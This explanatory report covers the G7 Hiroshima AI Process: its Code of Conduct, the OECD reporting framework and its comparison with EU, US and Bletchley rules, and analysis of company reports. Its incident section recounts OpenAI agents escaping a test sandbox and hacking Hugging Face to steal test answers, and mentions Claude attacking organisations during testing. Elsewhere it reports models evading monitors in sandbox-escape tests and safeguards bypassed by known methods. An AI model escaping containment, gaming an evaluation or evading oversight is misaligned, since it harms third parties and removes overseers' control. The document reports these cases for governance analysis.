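# Assessments of the Hiroshima AI Process in global AI governance

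## What is the Hiroshima AI Process, and how do companies report under it?

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is an effort by the G7 to agree on voluntary rules for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Its leaders started the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. The process produced a short list of Guiding Principles, a longer Code of Conduct and, in February 2025, a voluntary public reporting scheme. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the scheme at the G7's request. Much of the debate about the process concerns how much a voluntary arrangement can achieve, and it often depends on details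 of what the G7 wrote and what the OECD checks.

### From the summit to the Reporting Framework

In their communiqué of 20 May 2023, an extract of which is published by Japan's Cabinet Office, the leaders acknowledged that international governance of new digital technologies had "not necessarily kept pace". They told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and to hold discussions by the end of the year. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that has since partnered with the OECD, were to help. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported at the time that the suggested topics included copyright, transparency and foreign disinformation. They did not include weapons or self-copying models, which the Code covered five months later.

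The ministers worked quickly. In the G7 leaders' statement of 30 October 2023, the leaders welcomed the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct and called on developers to commit to the Code. On 1 December the ministers put the pieces together as the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. The G7 ministers' statement (2023) lists its four parts:

- an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI
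- the Guiding Principles
- the Code of Conduct
- "project-based cooperation", which means joint projects with bodies such as the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, among them a competition to test ideas against disinformation

The second and third parts overlap heavily. The 11 principles for developers are, almost word for word, the headings of the Code's 11 actions, and the Code adds a few paragraphs of explanation under each. In December the ministers extended the principles, "when and as relevant and appropriate", to everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth on digital literacy and sharing information about new risks. More importantly for what followed, they promised in their work plan for the next year to propose monitoring tools that would help organisations "stay accountable" for carrying out the actions.

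Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, acted on that promise. After a ministerial meeting in Trento in March, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the Code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from outside experts and piloted it between 9 July and 6 September. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries took part, including developers of advanced AI and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing. The G7 finalised the text in December, and the OECD opened the Reporting Framework on its website on 7 February 2025, according to the *News & Updates* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

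To bring in more governments, Japanese Prime Minister Kishida Fumio announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group on 2 May 2024. It consists of the G7 members and other governments that have declared support for the process. The group began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Kenya, Nigeria, Cambodia and Viet Nam were among those that joined later that year. The group had grown to 57 countries and one region by October 2025, according to the Japanese ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), and to 66 members by March 2026. A parallel Partners' Community of companies and international organisations had 38 members by then.

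These numbers measure little beyond diplomatic reach. In its action plan, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) describes itself as "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit of the HAIP". A government can be a member without changing a law or asking anything of its companies. The plan consists mostly of workshops, seminars and web pages that individual members have offered to organise. The Japanese ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) reports that 34 of the 66 members attended the Tokyo meeting that produced the plan.

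### The eleven actions of the Code

The Code of Conduct is soft law, meaning written norms that guide conduct but that no court or regulator can enforce as such. In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the governments offer "voluntary guidance" and "call on organizations to abide by the following actions", in proportion to the risks. Most of the actions are worded with "should" or "are encouraged to". The G7 occasionally uses a stronger verb but softens it in the same sentence, as when developers "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate".

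The 11 actions fall into three rough groups. Actions 1, 2, 5 and 6 are about managing risk. Developers should test their systems before release and at several points afterwards, both internally and through independent outside testers. The G7 names red-teaming as one method, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. The risks to look for include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. They also include discrimination, disinformation and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. After release, developers should watch for misuse and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying bounties. They should put their risk management policies in writing and train staff in them. They should also protect the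 model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from thieves and disloyal insiders.

Actions 3, 4 and 7 concern openness. The G7 wants developers to publish a transparency report for every significant new release, with details of the safety evaluations, the system's limits and the results of red-teaming. Developers should share information with one another and, "as appropriate", with public authorities about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, while protecting intellectual property. They should also develop watermarks or similar techniques, where technically feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated content.

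In the remaining actions (8 to 11), the G7 asks developers to prioritise safety research and uses of AI against problems such as climate change and disease, to contribute to international technical standards, and to look after data quality, privacy and copyright. For several of these, it would be hard to establish that a company had failed. An inspector could in principle find that a company had neglected to secure its model weights, but it is much less clear what would count as not having prioritised "the world's greatest challenges".

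The Code's scope and interim status affect almost every later assessment of it. The G7 aimed the Code at "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems" (a foundation model is a large model that others can adapt to many tasks), but set no threshold of computing power or capability, so each organisation decides whether it is covered. Organisations are to follow the Code's actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and jurisdictions may implement them in their own ways.

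If each jurisdiction sets its own AI rules, a company that works in many of them faces many sets of rules. The G7's answer is interoperability, a term that recurs in its statements from the Hiroshima communiqué onward. It means the degree to which work done to satisfy one jurisdiction's rules also serves under another's. For example, Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter write in *Bridging frameworks*, an article on the OECD's AI blog (2026), that a company that has gathered evidence to comply with the EU AI Act, the European Union's binding law on AI, can use the same evidence for its Hiroshima report. This saves effort but does not make the two sets of rules equivalent. The OECD's disclaimer for the reporting scheme says that participation "does not constitute compliance or equivalence with other frameworks".

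### Filing a report

The Reporting Framework is a questionnaire. To submit a report, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or that has adhered to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI, a set of principles. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reports that the OECD defines advanced AI systems for the framework as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. That definition would cover far more than the frontier models the Code is about, so the type of system hardly limits who can report.

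Version 1, in use from February 2025, had 39 questions in seven sections, with two to eight questions in each.

| Section | What the organisation describes |
|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | How it finds, tests for and assesses risks, alone and with others |
| 2. Risk management and information security | How it deals with security vulnerabilities and privacy incidents |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | Whether it publishes clear documentation of what its systems can and cannot do |
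| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | Its internal policies on risk and what it tells the public about them |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance mechanisms | How it lets users know that content comes from AI |
| 6. Research and investment to advance AI safety and mitigate societal risks | The safety research it carries out, funds or joins |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | How it tries to spread the benefits of AI and improve users' understanding |

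The OECD's questions closely follow the Code. Under action 1, for instance, developers commit to work with "relevant actors across sectors" on measures against risks, "in particular systemic risks". In section 1 of the questionnaire, the OECD asks how the organisation collaborates with stakeholders across sectors on such measures. A company is supposed to describe its methods, not just answer yes or no, but it can answer truthfully and at length without giving any test results.

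In Version 1, the OECD also set no page limit or format, and a company could write about one model, its practices as a whole, or a mix of both. Bogen and colleagues see the framework's particular contribution as information about the institution. The documentation a developer publishes with a new model describes that model, whereas a Hiroshima report is meant to give a "bird's-eye view" of how the organisation makes its decisions. They also think the freedom over format and scope makes reports harder to compare.

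After completing the form, the organisation attests that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the full report under the organisation's name and lists the organisation on its website under what it calls the HAIP brand. The organisation must file again at least every 12 months to stay on the list.

According to the OECD's FAQ, its staff check before publishing a report that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question, and that the links and other supporting materials open. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". This limited review is probably the most important fact about the scheme. The OECD may ask for further information, which it does not publish, but it does not undertake to test any claim against that information. Even the completeness check is light, since Bogen and colleagues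 found published reports in which companies had marked several questions "not applicable". The OECD says that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the Code.

The one enforcement provision allows the OECD to remove an organisation from its online list. It may do so if the organisation gave inaccurate information, acted inconsistently with its own report, proves ineligible, lets more than a year pass without a new report or ignores a request for more information. The OECD does not explain who would decide that information was inaccurate or that an organisation had acted inconsistently with its report. Since OECD staff do not examine the substance of reports, the evidence would presumably have to come from outside, for example from a journalist or a former employee. The reports are published in full, so such people can at least check a company's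 conduct against what it reported.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting form on 28 May 2026 in Paris, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The form keeps its seven themes and its link to the Code's 11 actions. The main change is that it now reflects an organisation's role. The OECD (2026) distinguishes model developers, application developers (who build products on top of models) and deployers (who use an AI system without necessarily having developed the model). Each can concentrate on the questions that fit its role. This addresses a problem with version 1, under which companies had told the OECD they were unsure whether to write as developers or as deployers.

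The form is also simpler, mainly to help small and medium-sized firms. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that this lets readers count how many organisations report a practice and read how they carry it out. Organisations can point to entries in an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI instead of writing a new description of each tool.

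The third change concerns AI agents, systems that pursue a task through a series of actions with limited human direction. The G7 wrote the Code before such systems were in wide use, and its closest reference to them is "system interaction and tool use", which it lists among the risks to health and safety. Version 2.0 includes direct questions about the risks specific to agents and the controls on them, as the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* describes. The OECD added these questions without waiting for the G7 to revise the Code.

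Version 2.0 appears to keep the same location requirement, since an organisation must still be based in an eligible jurisdiction, according to the questions and answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. But it invites a wider range of organisations to report. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page now addresses "developers, deployers, and providers of advanced AI systems", and the OECD spoke at the launch of reaching "beyond large model developers". Some of the first reports had already come from deployers and from firms with fewer than ten employees, so the change is clearer in who has pledged to report. The more than 50 organisations that had pledged by the launch include OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but also the Paris transport operator RATP, the online fashion retailer Zalando and a preparatory school in South Korea.

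In its instructions for the pilot, the OECD estimated that reporting would take three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation can gather the information. On the pilot's pages, the OECD again says it will verify location, completeness and working links, but will not assess the substance.

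## How does it compare with the EU AI Act, the White House commitments and the Bletchley Declaration?

The Hiroshima Code was one of several texts on advanced AI that appeared in 2023. In July, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. On 1 November, two days after the G7 published the Code, governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England issued the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most capable models. The EU was meanwhile negotiating its AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024. The four texts share much of their vocabulary but differ in who has to act and in what happens to those who do not.

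| | Hiroshima AI Process | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | White House commitments (2023) | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Soft law | Binding regulation | Voluntary pledges by companies | Political statement by governments |
| Who is addressed | Organisations developing advanced AI | Providers that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based | The companies that signed | Governments, with encouragement to developers |
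| What triggers a duty | An organisation's own decision to follow the Code or file a report | Placing a model on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk | A new model more powerful than those of mid-2023 | No defined trigger |
| What developers disclose | Transparency reports on new systems, and published answers to the OECD questionnaire | Risk and incident reports to the regulator in confidence, and a public summary of training content | Public reports on what new models can and cannot do | Nothing specific |
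| Who checks | OECD staff, for completeness only | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | No one | No one |
| What follows a breach | Possible removal from the OECD's list | Fines of up to 3% of yearly sales and, at worst, removal from the market | No set penalty | No penalty |
| Who takes part | The G7 and EU, with 66 Friends Group members | The 27 EU member states | 15 companies by September 2023 | 28 countries, including China, and the EU |

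China signed the Bletchley Declaration but is not a G7 member. *Shaping Global AI Governance* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the G7's narrow membership as a strength, because democracies can agree on human rights and the rule of law as well as on safety. It also notes that most companies developing advanced AI are based in G7 countries. That argument has weakened as Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have grown in importance. They cannot file a Hiroshima report because China does not meet the scheme's location requirement. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a Chinese company that offers a model in the EU has the same duties as an American one.

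### What the EU requires of model developers

Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring or credit scoring. Its chapter on general-purpose AI models is the part comparable to the Hiroshima Code. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

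*Article 55* of the EU AI Act places further duties on providers of the most capable models. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its "systemic risks" (roughly, large-scale harms that come with the most advanced capabilities), report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The law presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing effort. The G7 set no such threshold. But in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, and warned that the EU threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

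That chapter belongs to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is easily confused with the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. Signing the Code of Practice is optional, but the legal duties behind it are binding. Providers that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55, while others must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" (amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

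Signatories to the EU code adopt a written safety framework that states in advance what level of risk they would accept, and why. Before placing a model on the market, they identify its systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, they add safeguards and assess the model again. They must also give the AI Office a report on the model before release, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Much of this resembles Actions 1 and 5 of the Hiroshima Code, but under that code a company can describe a sensible process without committing to a level of risk at which it would withhold a model.

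The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The amendment did not change the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. It also enlarged the role of the AI Office, which now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

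It is less certain whether the AI Office can use these powers well. The experts who led the drafting wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In an open letter the following month, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about evaluation results. The EU therefore also depends heavily on self-reporting, with the difference that its officials can demand more information, evaluate a model themselves and impose a fine.

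### Would a Hiroshima report satisfy an EU duty?

The best available comparison of the two sets of requirements comes from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that also signed the open letter. In June 2026 it mapped version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework against the AI Act and the Code of Practice. Ségerie and Salter report in an article for the OECD's blog that 80% of the Hiroshima questions refer to requirements covered by the EU regime, and that 58% of those align with it strongly or partly.

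Taken together, the two figures mean that about 46% of all the questions align with EU rules, counting both strong and partial matches, so the overlap is much smaller than the 80% figure suggests. The other 54% either have no EU counterpart or deal with the same subject in a substantially different way. CeSIA measured only how much of the Hiroshima questionnaire has a counterpart in EU rules. This is useful to a company that has already done its EU paperwork, but it doesn't show how many EU duties a company would meet by filing a Hiroshima report.

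Judging by the texts, a Hiroshima report does not seem to satisfy any of the EU AI Act's requirements. The training summary has to follow the AI Office's template. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate and protect their models, and describing their usual practices does not meet that requirement. Incident reports must reach the AI Office within days, while Hiroshima reports are due once a year. A provider that has not signed the Code of Practice could perhaps attach its Hiroshima report to its case to the Commission for "alternative adequate means", but no one would have checked the report's substance.

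One advantage of the Hiroshima report is that anyone can read it. Ségerie and Salter describe the framework as voluntary and public, whereas the information that providers give the AI Office under Article 55 is subject to confidentiality rules, so outsiders will usually not see it.

### From White House pledges to control over releases

The Biden administration announced the first company commitments on 21 July 2023, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, lists eight commitments, covering red-teaming, information sharing, the security of model weights, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, labelling of AI-generated content, public reporting, safety research and work on major social problems.

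All eight subjects of the White House commitments reappear in the Hiroshima Code, sometimes in the same words. For instance, both documents ask developers to publicly report "capabilities, limitations" and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The G7's drafters very likely consulted the commitments as they wrote. They added actions on governance policies, technical standards and data protection, and addressed the Code to any organisation instead of a list of signatories.

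The White House commitments covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and others already released. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that added a binding requirement for developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

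The policy that followed relies on control over releases. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, traces this policy and calls the result a licensing system in practice. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

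Little of this is visible from outside. In November 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework works. American officials have far more influence over a release than the OECD does, but the public learns less about how they use that influence than it learns about a company's procedures from a Hiroshima report.

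### What Bletchley left to governments

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", while recognising that national approaches might differ. They said developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged "context-appropriate transparency" about dangerous capabilities. They set up no reporting scheme and gave developers no list of actions, which probably helps to explain how both China and the United States could sign the declaration.

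On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, reached a more practical agreement with leading companies that states should help test new models before and after release. That week, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

The institutes generally test models that developers voluntarily let them access. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter admired the British institute's recruitment of technical staff and noted that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The UK government has promised binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful systems, building on the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and at a later summit in Seoul.

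In a typical evaluation, testers ask a model expert questions, give it practical tasks such as hacking exercises in a closed environment, and try to get past its safeguards. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way and published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* in November 2024. They compared the model with earlier ones on biology, cyber and software tasks. The American team found that publicly known methods got past the model's built-in safeguards in most of the cases it tried.

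More recent work deals with models that may evade supervision. The British institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that when testers told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models evaded a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier models did.

A Hiroshima report provides different evidence from an institute's test. The test produces a result for a particular model under conditions that the testers control, and the result can contradict what the developer believes. But it cannot establish who in the company has the authority to stop a release, or whether staff are trained in the risk policy. A company can explain those things in its report, though readers have to trust its account. A company can also truthfully write that it tests its safeguards rigorously even if they fail most of the time.

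The institutes' mandates have also narrowed. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute, directed it towards threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was told to assess national security risks, evaluate foreign systems and act as industry's main contact in government. The Hiroshima Code still lists discrimination and threats to democratic values among the risks that developers should test for. Companies may increasingly report on those risks without any government tests to compare their statements with.

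### One serious incident under the four texts

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI was testing the models' offensive cyber skills in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, with some safety filters switched off. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

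Three of the Hiroshima Code's actions are relevant:

- **Action 1:** testing "should take place in secure environments", which this sandbox turned out not to be.
- **Action 2:** the G7 encourages organisations to document reported incidents, but only after deployment, so it does not clearly cover a model still in testing.
- **Action 4:** developers should "work towards" reporting incidents and share information with public authorities "as appropriate".

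The G7 did not define an incident, set a deadline or name an authority to receive the report. OpenAI's public statement would probably satisfy Action 4, and it is hard to say what would not, short of concealment. The Code does have one advantage here, because Action 4 covers a system's whole lifecycle and makes no exception for research.

The EU's rules are much more exact. Under Article 55(1)(c), a provider must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results:

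- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice adds deadlines for signatories, who have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that Article 3(49) does not list separately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives a maximum of 15 days for other cases, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The provider must report the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU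 and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

OpenAI informed the AI Office, but it is unclear whether the duty covers this case. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place "in real world conditions". MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that lawmakers and legal experts were asking how the exemption applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

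The Commission has since taken up the matter, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes as the first enforcement test of the law. In October the Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, and that Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations in December or January. They suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, which would give the Commission a case that does not depend on the reporting duty. OpenAI's breach came before the Commission's enforcement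 powers began on 2 August, although the duties already applied.

In the second White House commitment, companies pledge to work toward sharing information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, but it sets no deadline for reporting an incident. California, New York and Illinois now require reports of "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably did not have to file a report. Three of the four categories in those laws require actual harm, in one case more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and officials would often need a report to find out whether that had happened.

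The Bletchley signatories warned of "unintended issues of control", and the July breach is a good example. Their declaration does not require a developer to report such an event, or a government that learns of one to tell the other signatories.

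## What have the company reports shown so far?

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 Hiroshima reports from 44 organisations. Three groups have studied the reports in some depth: the OECD itself, a team led from the University of Tokyo, and the Brookings Institution together with the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American group that works on digital rights. The reports give a fair picture of the practices companies are willing to describe, but contain much less evidence of how well those practices work.

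### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025 and had 25 by the end of the year. Another 35 followed under version 2.0, according to the OECD's list of submitted reports. Sixteen of these came from organisations that had also reported in 2025, and 19 from newcomers. Japanese organisations filed the most reports in the first year. In 2026, when France held the G7 presidency, French organisations filed the most, with ten reports after none the year before.

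Nine organisations from the 2025 round had not filed again, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21. By the end of November, their last reports were all more than 12 months old, which is grounds for removing them from the list of participants. The old reports are still online.

Pledges have not reliably predicted which organisations report. The OECD (2026) named 56 organisations that had promised by May to use the new form, and 21 of them had done so six months later. Another 14 organisations, including Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi, reported without appearing on the list of pledges. Some of the remaining 35 may still file, because the OECD, which first asked for reports by 1 September so that it could include them in its next analysis, has since set a date of 15 January 2027.

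The record of the leading model developers is mixed:

| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Pledged in May 2026 | Reported under version 2.0 by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
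| xAI | No | No | No |

Meta and Mistral AI helped to shape the questionnaire. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that contributed to it. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 had filed a report. Low awareness can't explain why the others had not, because they had worked on the form, yet supporters of the scheme often give it as the reason for low participation.

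### What the companies describe

In September 2025, Perset and Fialho Esposito of the OECD published the first full analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which examined the first 20 reports by theme. They found that companies usually combine numerical measures of risk with expert judgement, and that many use red-teaming. Developers of highly capable models also set capability thresholds, levels of skill at which a model must have additional safeguards. The larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced methods for evaluating them.

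Companies described governing AI through dedicated AI teams, specialised committees, board oversight and incident response plans. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, companies that serve consumers tend to publish documents on what their models can do, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclose information in contracts. Companies commonly work with universities and governments, and less often with civil society.

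The clearest gap was in identifying where content comes from. Most organisations tell users through their policies or product design that AI is involved. But the OECD (2025) found that, apart from some large firms, few use watermarks, cryptographic signatures or similar technical tools, which the G7 asks developers to adopt where feasible. This finding is probably among the more reliable, since companies have little reason to understate what they do.

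Other conclusions are less well supported. The OECD's summary describes investment in AI safety as growing and governance efforts as expanding. This was the first round of reports, so there were no earlier ones to compare, and these statements presumably rest on the companies' own accounts. The summary also relies on words such as "many" and "most" where counts would be more useful.

The OECD is not an independent judge of whether the reports are useful, because it administers them and recruits new participants, though this does not make its analysis wrong. Its press release on the analysis quotes Amanda Craig, a Microsoft policy director, on the "valuable role" the framework can play. In February 2026, the OECD co-hosted an event in New Delhi with Japan's communications ministry and Infosys to present the framework, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026).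 Infosys, an Indian technology company, had filed a report two months earlier.

### One practice in two reports

Red-teaming is a good test of what a reader can learn from the company reports, because the OECD asked about it directly. Version 1 asked each company how it tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development, and gave red-teaming as the example.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives one of the fuller answers. OpenAI writes that it uses both human and automated red-teaming. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them, and had access to successive versions of the model for several months. OpenAI also names outside bodies that have tested its models, including the British and American AI safety institutes and two independent evaluation groups, METR and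 Apollo Research.

Readers learn from this answer that the programme exists, roughly how large it was for one model, and whom to ask for a second opinion. These claims are specific enough for a former tester or one of the named groups to dispute. But the answer omits how many attacks succeeded, how serious they were, and whether any delayed the launch. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI writes that findings "often lead to downstream mitigation efforts", without describing any. It refers readers to its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models, for more detail. The example in the answer was nearly a year old when OpenAI filed the report, and readers can't tell whether later models were tested the same way.

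OpenAI's answer on secure testing has a similar weakness. The company wrote in April 2025 that it runs certain tests in environments with restricted access, logging and monitoring. Fifteen months later, its agents escaped from a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. The 2025 description may have been accurate, but it gave readers no way to judge whether such an environment would contain an agent.

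Anthropic (2025) answered the same question on red-teaming with a single sentence directing the reader to a section of its online Transparency Hub, and it answered most of the questionnaire this way. On the hub, Anthropic describes internal and external red-teaming in general terms, as one of several techniques that it "may employ". Anthropic publishes a good deal about its models elsewhere, including detailed system cards, so its short report doesn't mean that it is unusually secretive. But a company can edit a web page at any time, so a report made of links doesn't preserve what the company told the public in a given year, and readers can't easily compare it with the next report.

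### Why the reports are hard to compare and to check

The broadest study so far is by Bogen and colleagues, published for Brookings and CDT in January 2026. They reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed civil society representatives, staff at major companies and people who had designed the framework. Unlike the earlier researchers, they also sought out organisations that knew of the framework but had not reported.

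The survey supports only modest conclusions because it used a convenience sample of whoever answered the team's invitations on LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of all respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. Respondents were probably already interested in AI governance, so awareness in the wider industry may well be lower.

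A review of the reports found that they ranged from 9 to 60 pages and differed in scope. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policies with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on a model. Eight were written mainly from a developer's perspective and six from a deployer's, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. If one company describes its general policy on testing and another describes the tests of a single model, a reader can't tell which tests more thoroughly.

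A report's length is a poor guide to its substance. The report from TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, is one of the longest in the list that Bogen and colleagues attach to their study, at 43 pages, but the company marked several sections "not applicable", saying it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. Microsoft's report has 60 pages, OpenAI's has 30, and Anthropic's has 10, about as many as the report from a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees.

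The contrast between Anthropic and the consultancy fits a wider pattern. Bogen and colleagues found that some of the developers with the most resources and under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms. These developers already publish safety frameworks and system cards, and many linked to them or paraphrased them loosely. Smaller firms had less to link to, so they wrote more of their answers in full. Bogen and colleagues suspect that competition and exposure to regulation also played a part. A large developer's lawyers will check every sentence for what it might commit the company to, and the open format lets the company choose what to disclose.

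The reports are even harder to check, because most organisations did not clearly separate what they already do from what they are planning or trying out. They described tests but rarely gave error rates, benchmark scores or other results. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the form, because many of its questions in effect asked whether an organisation does something. For instance, companies wrote that they had policies on privacy but said little about how they keep personal details out of training data.

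Several of the study's recommendations follow from this:

- The OECD should give developers, deployers and advisory firms separate guidance, and mix structured questions with open ones.
- It should publish examples of good answers and ask for some quantitative measures.
- Companies should answer within the form, even if that means copying text from elsewhere, and explain what any links contain.
- They should distinguish current practices from planned ones, and state which parts of a report an outside auditor has reviewed, when, and with what findings.

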